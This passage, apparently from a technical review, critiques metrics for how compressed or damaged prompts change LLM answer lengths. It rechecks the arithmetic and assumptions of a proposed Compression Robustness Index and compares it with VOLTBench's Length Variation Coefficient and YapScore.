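If answer lengths follow a normal distribution, the follow-up's own MBPP figures (an average of 1,020.4 tokens, with 74 percent of answers at the cap) give a μ of only about 1,040 tokens, not 2,000. An answer of 1,040 tokens is 57 times the length for whole prompts. The 2,000-token figure is much closer to the energy preprint's estimate, so Johnson may have combined numbers from the two studies. His MBPP figures are inconsistent with each other, so the lower estimate isn't reliable either.

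The estimate of 1,950 depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, which implies that about 9 percent of answers have fewer than zero tokens. A lognormal distribution avoids negative lengths and allows a longer tail, but when fitted to the same two figures from the energy preprint, it gives an absurd average of about 10¹⁷ tokens. The capped answers don't contain enough information to choose between such models. The 100-fold increase is therefore a guess, which could be tested by running the same prompts again with a much higher cap.

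### The Compression Robustness Index

Johnson also proposes a single score for how well a model copes with compressed prompts, the Compression Robustness Index (CRI). For each benchmark, he calculates

(Q_r / Q₀) × (1 − max(0, T_r − T₀) / T_max)

and then averages the results. Q₀ and Q_r are the pass rates for whole and compressed prompts, T₀ and T_r are the average answer lengths, and T_max is the output cap. The first part is the share of the original pass rate that remains. The second part subtracts a penalty for added length, and "max" means that shorter answers earn no bonus.

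Using the pass rates and lengths in Johnson's table for r = 0.3, the calculation is:

| Model | Benchmark | Pass rate retained | Length factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MBPP | 0.75/0.85 = 0.882 | 1 − 16.4/1,024 = 0.984 | 0.868 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval | 0.75/0.87 = 0.862 | 1 − 19.6/1,024 = 0.981 | 0.846 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 0.69/0.80 = 0.863 | 1 − 36.9/1,024 = 0.964 | 0.831 |
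| DeepSeek-Chat | MBPP | 0.02/0.56 = 0.036 | 1 − 1,002.3/1,024 = 0.021 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | HumanEval | 0.12/0.65 = 0.185 | 1 − 106.0/1,024 = 0.896 | 0.166 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | GSM8K | 0.19/0.72 = 0.264 | 1 − 624.5/1,024 = 0.390 | 0.103 |

The averages are 0.848 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.090 for DeepSeek-Chat, which match Johnson's scores. This confirms his arithmetic but not the data behind it, and the implausible pass rates for missing tasks strongly affect the result. Without a length penalty, the scores would be 0.869 and 0.161.

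A higher cap weakens the penalty. If DeepSeek's answers had the same lengths under a cap of 4,096 tokens, its score would rise from 0.090 to 0.143. But some answers would probably run longer under the higher cap, which could make the score rise less or even fall, so scores from tests with different caps aren't comparable.

The index also can't distinguish a general increase from a few extreme answers, because it uses average lengths. In the five-answer example, the average grows by 199 tokens, and the penalty would be the same if every answer had grown by 199.

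Compression can lose money even when a model has a high score. Johnson labels GPT-4o-mini "highly robust", but its answers grew by 16 tokens on MBPP, while the shorter prompts saved only about 21 input tokens. If an output token costs at least four times as much as an input token, that saving pays for at most about five extra output tokens. The same calculation gives a loss on HumanEval and GSM8K. The index doesn't reflect these losses because it compares the added text with the cap rather than with the tokens saved.

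Johnson's interval for GPT-4o-mini's score, 0.812 to 0.881, also looks too narrow. With 50 prompts per benchmark, chance variation in the pass rates alone would give an interval at least as wide as 0.79 to 0.91. His interval is about what you would get by counting all 150 answers as independent.

### Other measures of length

Some recent benchmarks measure how much answer length varies when the prompt is intact. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang et al., 2026) introduces VOLTBench, which gives a model the same long writing task five times. Its Length Variation Coefficient is the standard deviation of the five answer lengths divided by their mean.

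On a task with 100 sections, GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words with a coefficient of 33.9 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 176 words with a coefficient of 1.9 percent. A separate accuracy score implies that the task called for about 20,000 words, so Claude's more stable output was consistently less than 1 percent of the requested length. He et al. warn about this "pseudo-stability", in which a model's output length varies little because it always stops far too early.

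The coefficient of variation measures how much answer length varies when the prompt is undamaged. If it is 33.9 percent, the difference in length between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of about 48 percent of the average length, so an answer that is 1.5 times as long after damage could easily be due to chance. Rajeev and colleagues' counts of longer answers have no such baseline.

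*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* measures excess length in characters, so its metric, YapScore, doesn't depend on how each model divides text into tokens. The benchmark takes the median for each of three kinds of prompt and averages the medians. It also resamples by prompt, and a test of damaged prompts should do the same. Even scores based on medians can be uncertain. With 304 prompts, GLM-4.7's overall score was 66.3 characters, plus or minus 40.8.

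| Measure | Comparison | Includes correctness | Main problem for damage tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output expansion ratio | Damaged prompt with intact prompt | No | A few long answers can dominate the average |
| Compression Robustness Index | Damaged prompt with intact prompt | Yes | The score depends on the cap |
| Length Variation Coefficient | Repeated answers to one prompt | No | A model that always stops early looks stable |
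| YapScore | Answer with a minimal sufficient answer | No | It leaves out hidden reasoning |

*Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) comes closer to testing damaged prompts because it changes prompt length. Shortening prompts affected the consistency of the models' answers more than lengthening them did, while lengthening had the larger effect on measures of confidence. Measures of consistency and confidence can't replace a token count, because a model can be equally consistent and confident whether its answers are short or long.

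YapScore would need an adjustment for damaged prompts because the damage can change what counts as a sufficient answer. For example, the minimal answer to the benchmark's question about the largest planet in our solar system is "Jupiter". If truncation leaves only "What is the largest", the best short reply is something like "The largest what?" A researcher would have to write a new minimal answer for each damaged prompt that no longer contains the full question.
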